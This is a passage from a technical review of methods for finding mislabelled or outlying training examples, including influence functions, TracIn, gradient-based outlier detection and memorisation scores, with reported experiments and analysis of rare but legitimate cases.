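The first factor is exactly FI for two classes, so in logistic regression self-influence is FI multiplied by leverage. Suppose one email has a leverage of 0.3 and the model gives its label a probability of 0.9, while a second email has a leverage of 0.01 and its label gets 0.6. The second email ranks higher by loss (0.51 against 0.11), but the first has five times the self-influence (0.033 against 0.007).

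### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

With p parameters and n training examples, computing the Hessian H takes about np² operations and inverting it takes about p³. For a network with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, so computing it directly is impractical.

Koh and Liang rely on the fact that multiplying H by a vector doesn't require H itself. For one example, this product takes about as long as a gradient. They describe two ways to get H⁻¹v from such products:

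- Conjugate gradients finds the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt, which is H⁻¹v. Every step goes through the whole training set.
- Stochastic estimation starts from r = v and repeatedly replaces r with v + (I − H̃)r, where H̃ is the Hessian of the loss on one randomly chosen example or a small batch. After rescaling the loss so that the iteration doesn't blow up, r settles around H⁻¹v.

On 55,000 digit images, Koh and Liang got accurate results for logistic regression from ten runs of 5,000 steps each, fewer steps in total than there were images. Larger networks need more computation. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) write in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that the calculation usually takes hundreds to thousands of products. Random sampling also makes the estimates noisy. In *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling*, Koh, Lyu and colleagues (2024) tried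 to make a network forget one class of CIFAR10 images, and used the network's output probabilities to choose which images to sample. With 900 images, they matched the best result of random sampling, which used 1,300.

Explaining a single prediction requires computing H⁻¹∇L(z′) only once, then taking its dot product with each training gradient. Self-influence requires a separate H⁻¹∇L(z) for every training example. If each of these takes 1,000 single-example steps, scoring the whole training set takes about as much computation as 1,000 passes through the data.

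A second difficulty is that the Hessian of a neural network often has zero or negative eigenvalues, so H⁻¹ may not exist, or multiplying by it may give a vector that points the wrong way. The standard remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the diagonal of H. Researchers also often replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which never has negative eigenvalues. It keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs and ignores the curvature of the network itself.

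The Gauss–Newton matrix also relates self-influence to FI in a neural network, because with the usual classification loss it is the average over the training set of FI's matrix G, computed for the parameters instead of the input. FI compares the squared change in an example's loss with the change in that example's own output probabilities, while self-influence compares it with the change in the output probabilities of all the training examples together. That total includes the example itself, so self-influence can't exceed FI, and damping only lowers self-influence. An example that the network has memorised with a probability of 0.999 therefore has a self-influence of at most 0.001, even if deleting it and retraining would raise its loss enormously. Self-influence can still rank equally well-fitted examples by leverage, which the loss can't do, but only if the network has some error left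 on them.

The approximation that scales best is Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC). *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) breaks it into steps. After switching to the Gauss–Newton matrix, K-FAC drops all interactions between layers, leaving one block per layer. It then treats the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs as independent, which reduces each block to a combination of two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have two million in total. EK-FAC refines this by re-estimating the curvature along each of the directions that K-FAC finds.

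*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes how much computation self-influence scores currently take for language models. Fitting K-FAC takes one pass over the training data, and EK-FAC's correction takes another. After that, an example's self-influence needs only its gradient and a few small matrix products per layer, so scoring the whole set takes roughly one more pass. Using EK-FAC as the starting point for an iterative method is more accurate. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports that this takes only a few hundred extra steps per query, which adds little to the computation EK-FAC already requires. For self-influence, however, every training example is a query, so the extra steps must be repeated for each one.

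### Early tests

Koh and Liang first checked the formula on logistic regression with ten classes of handwritten digits. They picked a misclassified test image, took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, and deleted them one at a time. The predicted changes in the test loss closely matched the actual changes.

They then trained a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters on 10% of the digits. It hadn't converged after 500,000 steps, and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they used a damping of 0.01. For each of the 100 most influential images, they measured the actual change by deleting the image and continuing training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

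Their test of outlier detection used the Enron spam dataset, with 4,147 training emails and 1,035 test emails. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the training emails, about 415, and simulated a person who checks emails in a given order and corrects the wrong labels. Ordering the emails by self-influence repaired the data with fewer checks than ordering them by loss, and both did better than a random order, over 40 repetitions with different flipped labels. The model was a logistic regression on word counts, the kind of model for which the formula works best, so the experiment doesn't show that the advantage carries over to neural networks. The data also contained no rare but correct emails that the method could flag by mistake.

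Another of Koh and Liang's experiments involved rare cases. They trained a logistic regression to predict hospital readmission for about 20,000 diabetic patients, after removing 20 of the 24 children under ten from the training set. Three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model got many children in the test set wrong. For one such child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The mixed derivative showed that the "child" feature was an important reason for their influence. None of the four records was an error. The problem was that there were too few children, and deleting the three harmful records would have left only one.

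Zhu and Cangelosi tried self-influence on a convolutional network trained on the standard digit images, without adding any errors. They judged 16 of the 20 highest-scoring images to be mislabelled or ambiguous.

### Fragility

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) was the first large test on deeper networks, and its results were discouraging. It compared influence estimates with retraining on datasets ranging from 150 iris flowers to ImageNet. On the iris data, where computing the exact Hessian was feasible, the rank correlation was 0.97 for a small network trained with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On handwritten digits, using the test image with the highest loss, the Pearson correlation was 0.95 for a small convolutional network and 0.24 for ResNet50. For the same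 small network, rank correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

On CIFAR10, several networks gave better influence estimates without weight decay. The estimates were also much worse for training images of moderate influence than for the most influential ones, though this matters less for finding outliers.

On ImageNet, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15, but Basu and colleagues doubted their own ground truth. Training the original model for two more epochs on all the data lowered the loss on one of the two test images by 0.68, a change that could easily hide the effect of deleting one image out of 1.2 million.

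Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the flower experiment 50 times per setting and found no significant effect of depth or width in these small networks. They attributed part of the fragility to how researchers check the estimates, because a network that continues training after a deletion can jump out of its minimum. On larger networks, however, their correlations also fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

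### What the formula predicts in a neural network

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explained much of the mismatch by splitting it into five parts. Three come from asking a different question from "what if we retrained without this example?":

- Retraining usually starts from random parameters, while the formula describes a small move from the trained ones.
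- Damping amounts to a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters.
- Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so retraining also includes the effect of further training.

The other two parts are actual errors, one from the linear approximation and one from solving for H⁻¹v inexactly. In nearly all the neural network experiments, the three differences in the question were larger than both errors.

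They then worked out what the formula does estimate. Starting from the trained network, we raise the loss on z slightly, while penalising any change in the predictions on the training set and any movement of the parameters. They call the result the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For digit classifiers, the table gives the correlation between the influence estimates and the change in test loss under each procedure.

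| Network | Retrain from scratch | Continue training without the example | PBRF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues deleted training examples at random, whereas Koh and Liang deleted the most influential ones, which probably explains some of the gap between these figures and 0.86.

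Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding mislabelled examples. That seems plausible, because if an example's loss rises a lot when the network barely changes elsewhere, the rest of the data doesn't support that example, which is a reasonable definition of an outlier. But someone who wants to downweight an example and retrain needs to know what retraining will do, so the relevant correlations are those in the first two columns.

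Their approach still starts from a finished network, but *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) derives estimates that also work during training. It treats training as a Bayesian calculation that produces a probability distribution over the parameters, with each example contributing one factor. Removing an example means dividing by its factor. For the common families of distributions, this division becomes a subtraction, so the estimated effect of removing a group of examples is the sum of the individual effects. Standard training methods such as stochastic gradient descent and Adam are approximate versions of this calculation, so the subtraction makes sense at any step.

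With a Gaussian distribution, the sensitivity to an example is its prediction error times the variance of the prediction. In linear regression, this product is exact if the variance comes from the model fitted without the example. For (10,0), the error is 0.8 and the variance term is 11.5, so deleting the example moves the fitted value by 9.2. For (4,4), the error is 2.0 and the variance term is 0.25, so deleting it moves the fitted value by 0.5. Koh and Liang's formula is a special case of the equation.

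Like FI, this product is close to zero for a memorised example. Estimates from before the network has fitted the example might avoid this, much as averaging over epochs does for Garg and colleagues' curvature score. Nickl and colleagues mainly tested whether sensitivities from the training data alone can track a network's test loss during training, and showed that they can.

### No single solution

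A large network usually has many sets of parameters that fit the training data equally well. *Set-Valued Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Wang and Ban, 2025) gives the example of a network that multiplies its input by two weights, w₁ and w₂. The training data are (1,2) and (2,4), so any weights with w₁w₂ = 2 fit perfectly. At w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, increasing w₁ slightly while decreasing w₂ twice as fast leaves the loss at zero to second order, so the Hessian has no inverse and the formula is undefined.

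They study how the whole set of solutions moves. If the inputs change to 0.8 and 1.6, the solutions become the pairs with w₁w₂ = 2.5. Near (1,2), their method allows, to first order, every small change (v₁, v₂) with 2v₁ + v₂ = 0.4. When the Hessian has an inverse, the method allows only one change, which matches the influence function. For fully connected ReLU networks, they also prove under certain assumptions that the solution set moves by at most a constant times the size of the change in the data.

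This is a serious objection to predicting the parameters after retraining, but it matters less for self-influence. In the example, every solution computes the same function, so they all have the same loss on each training point. Larger networks are different, since two solutions that make the same predictions on the training set may make different predictions for an example once it has been deleted. The method also deals with changed inputs and doesn't produce an outlier score.

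### Deleting many examples at once

Kocijan and Bowman (2020) tried to use influence to choose training data. They trained the language model RoBERTa on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and estimated each example's influence on the validation loss for MNLI, a similar dataset from more varied sources. About 40% of the examples were estimated to be beneficial. Training on those alone made the model much worse on MNLI than training on a random subset of the same size. Training only on the examples estimated to be harmful was similarly bad.

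Kocijan and Bowman noted that if the scores had been pure noise, a subset chosen by them would have performed like a random one, so the scores must have contained some information. They couldn't explain what that information was. One problem is that the formula assumes a small change in weight, whereas keeping 40% of the data means deleting 60%. Bae and colleagues later found that the error of this linear approximation rises sharply as more examples are removed.

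They also kept only the middle-ranked examples, dropping those with the largest influence in either direction. Of their experiments, this is the closest to trimming outliers. Training on these examples did about as well as training on a random subset, or slightly better. No subset beat the full training set.

### How well current estimates match retraining

Recent studies mostly avoid deleting single examples, because the randomness of training can hide the effect. The usual measure is the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data and record each retrained model's loss on a test point. They also predict each loss by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the correlation between the predicted and recorded losses,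 averaged over test points.

Zhu and Cangelosi used 100 random halves of the training data and 2,000 test images. The correlations were moderate, at 0.50 for handwritten digits and 0.47 for clothing images with a simple convolutional network, 0.46 for flower species with ResNet50, and 0.43 for photographs of food with a vision transformer. Unlike the results for single deletions, they fall only slightly as the networks get larger.

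Hong and colleagues measured how much the Hessian approximation matters, using small networks on 1,797 images of digits and about 5,000 retrainings per setting. More accurate curvature gave better estimates. The exact Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix did best, followed by the version without interactions between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. Every method did worse on deeper networks. In an eight-layer network trained for 1,000 epochs, ignoring interactions between layers caused about 47% of the total drop in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC, and skipping EK-FAC's correction caused 39%. Hong and colleagues caution that the ranking may not hold for larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear improvement from EK-FAC's correction in their language models.

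Sindlinger and colleagues used a different check. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and trained second versions on the same text without the sentences that showed some property, such as a grammatical construction. If only the model trained on the full text had learned the property, the removed sentences should rank as influential. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the property, and the results varied with the property, model size and approximation.

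They also rescaled every gradient to length one, so that a few examples with very large gradients wouldn't dominate the rankings. This makes sense for tracing where a prediction came from, but the method then can't find outliers, because every example's influence on itself equals one.

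## Scoring examples from their gradients alone

Most of the computation in an influence function goes into the inverse Hessian. Dropping it leaves only the gradient of the example's own loss, which takes a single backward pass to compute. The gradient's length measures how strongly the example moves the parameters in a training step.

Wrong labels produce long gradients. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) describes a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR10 with 10% of the labels wrong. Throughout the first 50 epochs, the mislabelled images contributed nearly as much total gradient length as the correctly labelled ones, so on average a mislabelled image's gradient was almost nine times as long.

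### TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, turned this idea into a score called TracIn. If gradient descent takes a step of size η on one example z, the parameters move by −η∇L(z, θ). To first order, the loss at another point z′ then falls by

η ∇L(z′, θ) · ∇L(z, θ)

Summing the first-order estimates of the fall in loss at z′ over every training step that uses z approximates how much z lowered that loss. On handwritten digits, the single-step estimates had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss.

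Replaying every step would take too much computation, so Pruthi and colleagues evaluate the gradients only at checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. Setting z′ equal to z gives the TracIn version of self-influence:

Σᵢ ηᵢ ‖∇L(z, θᵢ)‖²

An example's score is the squared length of its gradient at each checkpoint, weighted by the step size. Weighting all checkpoints equally worked about as well.

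TracIn measures how much an example reduced the loss during training, rather than the effect of deleting it. If a training set contains two copies of an image, deleting one changes the model very little, so an influence function gives each copy a low score. TracIn still counts the loss reduction from both copies.

### Why one checkpoint is not enough

For a classifier's last layer, the gradient is the product of two vectors, the prediction error and the example's features. The error is the predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the label and 0 elsewhere, and the features are the outputs of the previous layer. The squared length of the gradient is therefore the squared length of the error times the squared length of the features.

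With two classes, the error factor is 2(1 − P(t))². It falls from 1.62 when the label has a probability of 0.1 to 0.02 at 0.9 and 0.000002 at 0.999. At the final checkpoint, this score therefore misses memorised errors, as FI does, but earlier checkpoints can still catch them.

The five-point regression shows the same effect. The squared length of a point's gradient is 4e²(1 + x²), where e is the residual. Suppose gradient descent on the mean squared error starts from the line y = 0 and takes steps of size 0.01.

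| Point | Squared gradient length after 10 steps | At the end of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1,1) | 3 | 20 |
| (2,2) | 37 | 3 |
| (3,3) | 187 | 26 |
| (4,4) | 597 | 272 |
| (10,0) | 2,021 | 259 |

After ten steps, (10,0) scores more than three times as high as any other point. By the end of training, the line has moved towards (10,0), and (4,4) scores slightly higher. The first step would also be a bad time to score the points, because the starting line passes through (10,0), so that point's gradient is zero.

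Without the Hessian, the score depends on where the x scale starts. The factor 1 + x² resembles leverage, but measuring x from 10 instead of 0 would reduce it from 101 to 1 for the point (10,0), although the fitted line would be the same. In a network, the score similarly depends on which layers we include and how the architecture scales them.

Pruthi and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints while the loss is falling steadily, rather than during the unstable start of training or after convergence. On digits, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the full step-by-step scores than those from the last checkpoint. On CIFAR10, the 30th checkpoint flagged relatively many mislabelled deer and frogs, while the 150th flagged more trucks, probably because the network learned the classes at different times.

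The best time to score examples also depends on the architecture. Doan, Gu and Alouani (*Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, 2026) trained small convolutional networks on data with 5% of the labels wrong. The loss on the mislabelled images approached zero much faster in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values within each batch. Scores from late checkpoints would presumably miss more label errors in such networks.

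Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn on CIFAR10 by changing 10% of the labels to the most plausible wrong class. Using nine checkpoints and only the last layer, TracIn placed over 80% of the wrong labels in the top 20% of its ranking, so a person would check 10,000 images to find a little over 4,000 errors. Influence functions placed fewer than half of the errors in their top 20%, but they used only the final network, which had reached 99.6% training accuracy. Much of TracIn's advantage may therefore come from the checkpoints. *f-INE* (2025) reports a smaller gap on digits with 20% of the labels wrong, where its own score matched TracIn and beat influence functions by about 4%.

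Saved checkpoints may be unnecessary if the score is good enough. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) proposes a "label-swap" score that uses only the final model. Across 22 settings, it was statistically tied with TracIn summed over all saved checkpoints, and it beat every other final-model score in every setting.

A high score doesn't always mean that an example is rare. Pruthi and colleagues found that, in data on Californian house prices, self-influence was highest in densely populated areas and lowest in sparsely populated ones.

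### Outlier Gradient Analysis

Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, use the whole gradient vector instead of just its length. Their method, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has four steps:

1. Train the network and compute the gradient of each training example's loss at the final parameters, usually for the last layer only.
2. Run an outlier detector on these gradients. The main choice is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and treats points that end up alone after a few splits as outliers. A simpler choice is to flag the longest gradients, measured by the sum of absolute values (L1) or by ordinary length (L2).
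3. Remove a fixed share of the examples, called the budget. The main image experiments use 5%.
4. Retrain on the rest.

The L2 version ranks examples exactly as TracIn self-influence does with only the final checkpoint, so it has the same trouble with memorised examples.

Chhabra and colleagues justify the method with the influence function, which estimates an example's effect on the total loss as the dot product of its gradient with a vector that is the same for every example. The gradient therefore determines whether the example is harmful. They also assume that harmful examples are a small minority, so their gradients should be outliers.

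This argument has two gaps. First, the gradients of harmful examples all have a dot product of the same sign with a fixed vector, but an outlier detector flags gradients far from the rest in any direction. Second, a rare but valid photograph that helps the model can have a gradient as unusual as that of a mislabelled one.

The minority assumption also may not hold. Chhabra and colleagues say it clearly does because the training loss is an average over all examples, but a low average doesn't limit how many examples hurt performance on new data. In Kocijan and Bowman's language experiment, only about 40% of the examples were estimated to have a beneficial influence, though this was on a different dataset from the one they came from. Errors can also be common enough to form their own group. If annotators consistently label one kind of deer as a horse, the gradients of those examples will resemble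 each other, and an isolation forest may treat them as normal.

### The half-moons test

The first neural-network test used two interlocking half-moons of points, one per class. The training set had 250 points, 20 of them mislabelled, and the test set had 100.

| Method | Detection accuracy | Test accuracy after removal and retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No removal | – | 90% |
| Confidence in the label | 82% | 89% |
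| Influence function with exact Hessian | 90% | 90% |
| Isolation forest on gradients | 96% | 96% |
| Gradient length (L1 or L2) | 98% | 87% |

Chhabra and colleagues don't define detection accuracy. If it counts all 250 points, a method that flags nothing would score 92%, because 230 labels are correct. Three of the values are consistent with each method flagging 25 points. A method would then score 82% if it found none of the 20 errors, 90% if it found ten, and 98% if it found all of them. The isolation forest's 96% would fit 18 errors among 26 flagged points.

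If this reading is right, the confidence scores did worse than random selection, which would find two errors on average. That is strange, because in a two-class network the length of the last-layer gradient is 1 − P(t) times the length of the features, up to a constant, so gradient length and confidence should give fairly similar rankings unless feature length varies a lot between examples. The baselines may not have been set up well.

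The drop to 87% after removing all the errors and five sound examples is also strange, but it could easily be chance, since the standard error at 90% accuracy with 100 test examples is 3 percentage points. The isolation forest's rise to 96% is two standard errors, which is only suggestive.

### Real annotation errors

The more informative tests use CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, in which crowd workers relabelled the CIFAR images. The versions of CIFAR-10N use the majority label of three annotators, a single annotator's label, or the worst of the three labels. Chhabra and colleagues trained a ResNet-34, removed 5% of the images, retrained, and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows test accuracy, with the share of wrong labels in the header.

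| Method | Majority (9%) | One annotator (17%) | Worst (40%) | CIFAR-100N (40%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No removal | 90.87 | 89.17 | 82.27 | 57.36 |
| Confidence in the label | 91.38 | 90.09 | 83.65 | 60.51 |
| TracIn, last checkpoint only | 91.47 | 89.98 | 83.38 | 60.73 |
| Self-influence by stochastic estimation | 92.07 | 89.58 | 83.01 | 59.48 |
| Gradient length, L1 | 91.86 | 90.66 | 84.20 | 60.32 |
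| Gradient length, L2 | 92.21 | 90.25 | 82.99 | 61.40 |
| Isolation forest | 91.36 | 90.20 | 83.72 | 60.99 |

Every method helped, even though each removed only 2,500 images. With 40% of its labels wrong, CIFAR-10N contains about 20,100 errors, so the removals could eliminate at most an eighth of them. At least 37% of the labels used for retraining were still wrong.

The differences between methods are less convincing. A gradient-length version is best in each column, but not always the same one, and someone without clean test labels couldn't tell in advance which would be best. In the worst-label column, the isolation forest was only 0.07 points ahead of plain confidence, far less than the variation between runs. The budget mattered as much as the method. In the same column, L2 gradient length scored 84.48 with a 2.5% budget, 82.99 with 5% and 84.43 with 12.5%. At 12.5%, TracIn with the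 last checkpoint was best, at 84.49.

The comparison also put the competing methods at a disadvantage. It used only the last checkpoint for TracIn, which removes that method's main advantage. Except for the self-influence versions, the competing influence-based methods estimated each example's effect on the total training loss. At an exact minimum the training gradients add up to zero, so this effect is zero for every example. Any signal in these scores must come from weight decay or from training that stopped short of a minimum.

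Chhabra and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in four text tasks, then fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on the 70% of examples that each method rated best. The isolation forest did best on three tasks and tied on the fourth. It did less well on 50,000 ImageNet images with 40% of the labels flipped, where it raised accuracy from 49.2% to 50.3%, while last-checkpoint TracIn reached 51.0% and L1 gradient length 51.5%.

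Scoring from gradients alone has a clearer advantage in speed. On the majority-label version of CIFAR-10N, scoring took about half a second with gradient length, 2 seconds with the isolation forest and 30 seconds with stochastically estimated self-influence.

### Stability between training runs

A score is of little use if it flags different examples each time someone trains the network. *Make Every Example Count* (Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova, 2023) trained language models twice under different conditions and compared the self-influence rankings. The table shows results for the question-answering dataset Natural Questions, with self-influence computed from the last layers using an influence function that approximates the Hessian by the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

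| Difference between the two models | Overlap of the top 10% | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batch size, data order and starting parameters | 88% | 0.93 |
| Model size (220 million or 770 million parameters) | 42% | 0.43 |
| Type of attention | 42% | 0.29 |

The top 10% of two unrelated rankings would overlap by 10%. TracIn was about as stable as the influence function when only the training conditions changed. Earlier work had found rank correlations below 0.07 for influence on other examples. Self-influence is therefore much more reproducible than influence in general, but the ranking depends on the architecture as well as the data. On a very noisy set of web translations, the top 10% overlapped by only 41% to 65% even with the same architecture.

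A score can be stable without finding mistakes. Bejan and colleagues shuffled 10% of the Natural Questions labels and found 94% of the shuffled examples in the top 30% of the ranking, but only 29% in the top 20%. They suggest that other, more harmful outliers ranked higher. Among 205 examples that experts had checked by hand, none of those with wrong labels were in the top 20%. The sample is small, but this suggests that randomly shuffled labels are a poor substitute for natural errors.

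### Using the features that survive memorisation

The dot product of two last-layer gradients is the dot product of the prediction errors times the dot product of the features. When the network memorises an example, its prediction error shrinks to almost zero, but its features remain useful for comparison. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (Dang, Nguyen and Inoue, 2025) uses only the features. For each training example, the method finds the examples with the most similar features in a separate labelled set, usually of 1,000 examples. The score is the share of these neighbours that have the same label as the training example, and a low share suggests a labelling error.

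The method was tested by fine-tuning the language model BERT on web-search snippets in eight topics and on film reviews in two classes. With 10% of the labels changed at random, detection accuracy using cosine similarity was 89% on the snippets and 73% on the reviews. When the wrong labels were concentrated in a dense cluster, to imitate an attacker, accuracy was 64% on the snippets and 63% on the reviews, probably because the network learns a consistent group of wrong labels as a real pattern and adjusts its features to match.

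Removing the 20% of snippets that each method ranked as most suspicious gave mixed results. With random errors, cosine similarity raised test accuracy from 88.6% to 89.4%, while TracIn lowered it to 85.5%. With systematic confusion between topics, ranking snippets by confidence in the label worked best, raising accuracy from 82.5% to 87.4%, while cosine similarity raised it to 85.0%.

### Choosing between the scores

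| Score | Computation per example | What it needs | Main blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | One forward pass | Final network | Errors that the network has fitted |
| FI | One backward pass per class | Final network | Same as the loss, for whole images |
| Input curvature over training | About 11 backward passes per epoch | Every epoch's network | Loses its lead when many labels are wrong |
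| Self-influence with EK-FAC | About three passes over the data in total | Final network near a minimum | Memorised examples, groups of similar errors |
| TracIn self-influence | One gradient per checkpoint | Saved checkpoints | Errors that the network fits before the first checkpoint |
| Gradient outliers | One gradient, plus the detector | Final network | Memorised examples, errors that form a large group |
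| Feature similarity | One forward pass, plus a search | Separate labelled set | Errors concentrated in one region |

Loss is a sensible baseline, but better options exist. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* compares several ways to choose which images to remove before retraining a vision transformer. Removing the examples its audit flagged worked better than removing the same number by loss in 10 of 11 settings. Confident Learning did as well as the audit but needed four extra training runs. All three methods beat removing nothing in every setting.

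The broadest comparison, *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024), tested ten detectors, including self-influence and TracIn, on 19 text and tabular datasets and found no clear winner. It used about three million trained models, all of them linear models or boosted decision trees, so the results may not carry over to deep networks. The most consistent detector uses the gradient's direction, which scores based only on gradient length ignore. It compares each example's gradient with the average gradient of a batch that doesn't contain the example, and treats disagreement in direction as a sign of error.

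George and colleagues also found that a detector's ability to rank errors was only mildly related to the accuracy of the model trained after filtering. All the detectors need a threshold, and some clean data to choose it. When the researchers tuned the threshold on a validation set with the same kinds of errors as the training set, the best choice was usually to remove nothing. Most detectors removed minority-class examples more aggressively than majority-class ones.

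## Separating errors from rare but legitimate cases

All of the scores so far also flag some good examples, and the harm depends on which ones. Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples: 500 errors, 2,500 rare but legitimate cases and 47,000 typical examples. Suppose also that a score flags 90% of the errors, 40% of the rare cases and 1% of the typical examples.

| Kind of example | Number | Flagged | Share of the flagged list |
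| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors | 500 | 450 | 23% |
| Rare legitimate cases | 2,500 | 1,000 | 52% |
| Typical examples | 47,000 | 470 | 24% |
| Total | 50,000 | 1,920 | |

This detector is good by the usual measures, catching 90% of the errors and flagging only 3% of the legitimate examples. But errors are so scarce that they make up less than a quarter of the flagged examples. Deleting everything flagged would discard more than three legitimate examples for every error, including 40% of all the rare ones.

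A stricter threshold would probably raise the share of real errors among the flagged examples just by flagging fewer of them, which makes detectors harder to compare. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding*, studied cleaning methods that choose their own threshold from the data. When every method removed the same number of examples, most differences between methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 shrank or vanished at low to moderate corruption.

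### What a single example is worth

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives the main theoretical reason to keep rare examples. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as the different species and camera angles in images of birds. A few subpopulations are common and a long tail of them are rare, so many will appear in a training set exactly once, as what Feldman calls singletons. Feldman assumes that a model can't reliably label a subpopulation it has never seen, so it can only get a singleton right by memorising its label.

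Whether memorising is worthwhile depends on how often the subpopulation will come up again. Feldman proves that a learning method's expected error exceeds the best achievable error by at least τ₁ for every singleton in the training set that the trained model gets wrong, where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here n is the number of training examples, α is a subpopulation's frequency, and E averages over the frequencies that subpopulations might have. The chance of seeing a subpopulation exactly once is nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once.

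Suppose 500 subpopulations each have a frequency of 1 in 50,000, and each has one example in a training set of 50,000. Together they account for 1% of future cases. If the model would get all of those cases right when trained with the 500 examples and all of them wrong without them, dropping the examples lowers accuracy by one percentage point. The actual drop would be smaller, because the model may guess some of the labels correctly without the examples and may fail on some cases even with them.

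For a more realistic long tail, Feldman uses a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. Dropping 500 singletons raises the error by up to about half a percentage point. In a ten-class problem, where the best achievable error is about 15%, fitting none of the singletons raises the error by about 7 percentage points.

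However, memorising an example brings no significant benefit if its subpopulation is much rarer than 1/n. Feldman shows that τ₁ is tiny when every subpopulation is either common or much rarer than 1/n. For instance, if no rare subpopulation has a frequency above 1/(2n²), a model that fits no singletons loses at most 1/n in accuracy, or 0.002 percentage points with 50,000 examples. The case for keeping rare examples therefore depends on there being many subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n.

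Feldman also extends the argument to wrong labels. The loss in accuracy from not fitting a singleton is multiplied by a margin, which is the probability that its observed label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative. With two classes and 20% of singletons mislabelled, the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so fitting every singleton still improves expected accuracy, even though some of the labels are wrong. But when a mislabelled example comes from a common subpopulation, the other examples reveal its correct label, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm.

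### Memorisation scores

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real networks. They used the memorisation score of a training example i:

mem(i) = P(a model trained with i gets i right) − P(a model trained without i gets i right)

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. This is self-influence measured by retraining, in accuracy instead of loss. Cross-influence applies the same comparison to a different example j from the test set:

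infl(i, j) = P(a model trained with i gets j right) − P(a model trained without i gets j right)

Leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs for a set of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. They could then estimate every example's memorisation score from the same set of networks, by comparing those that had trained on the example with the rest. They used 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. With 4,000 networks, the standard error of a score is at most about 0.017.

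About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 images scored above 0.25. MNIST had much less memorisation, which fits the theory, since handwritten digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

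The memorised ImageNet images were more useful for training than random ones, even though some were mislabelled. Removing every example a network has memorised is therefore a poor way to clean a dataset.

### Why training data alone can't settle it

Feldman and Zhang found that the images with scores near 1 were a mixture of atypical, highly ambiguous and mislabelled ones. This follows from how the score is defined. If networks trained on a cat labelled "dog" always answer "dog" for it, and networks trained without it do so 2% of the time, its score is 0.98. If networks trained on a dataset's only photograph of an unusual breed of dog always classify it correctly, and networks trained without it do so 5% of the time, its score is 0.95. Both scores are high because networks rarely predict the label after training on only the rest of the data.

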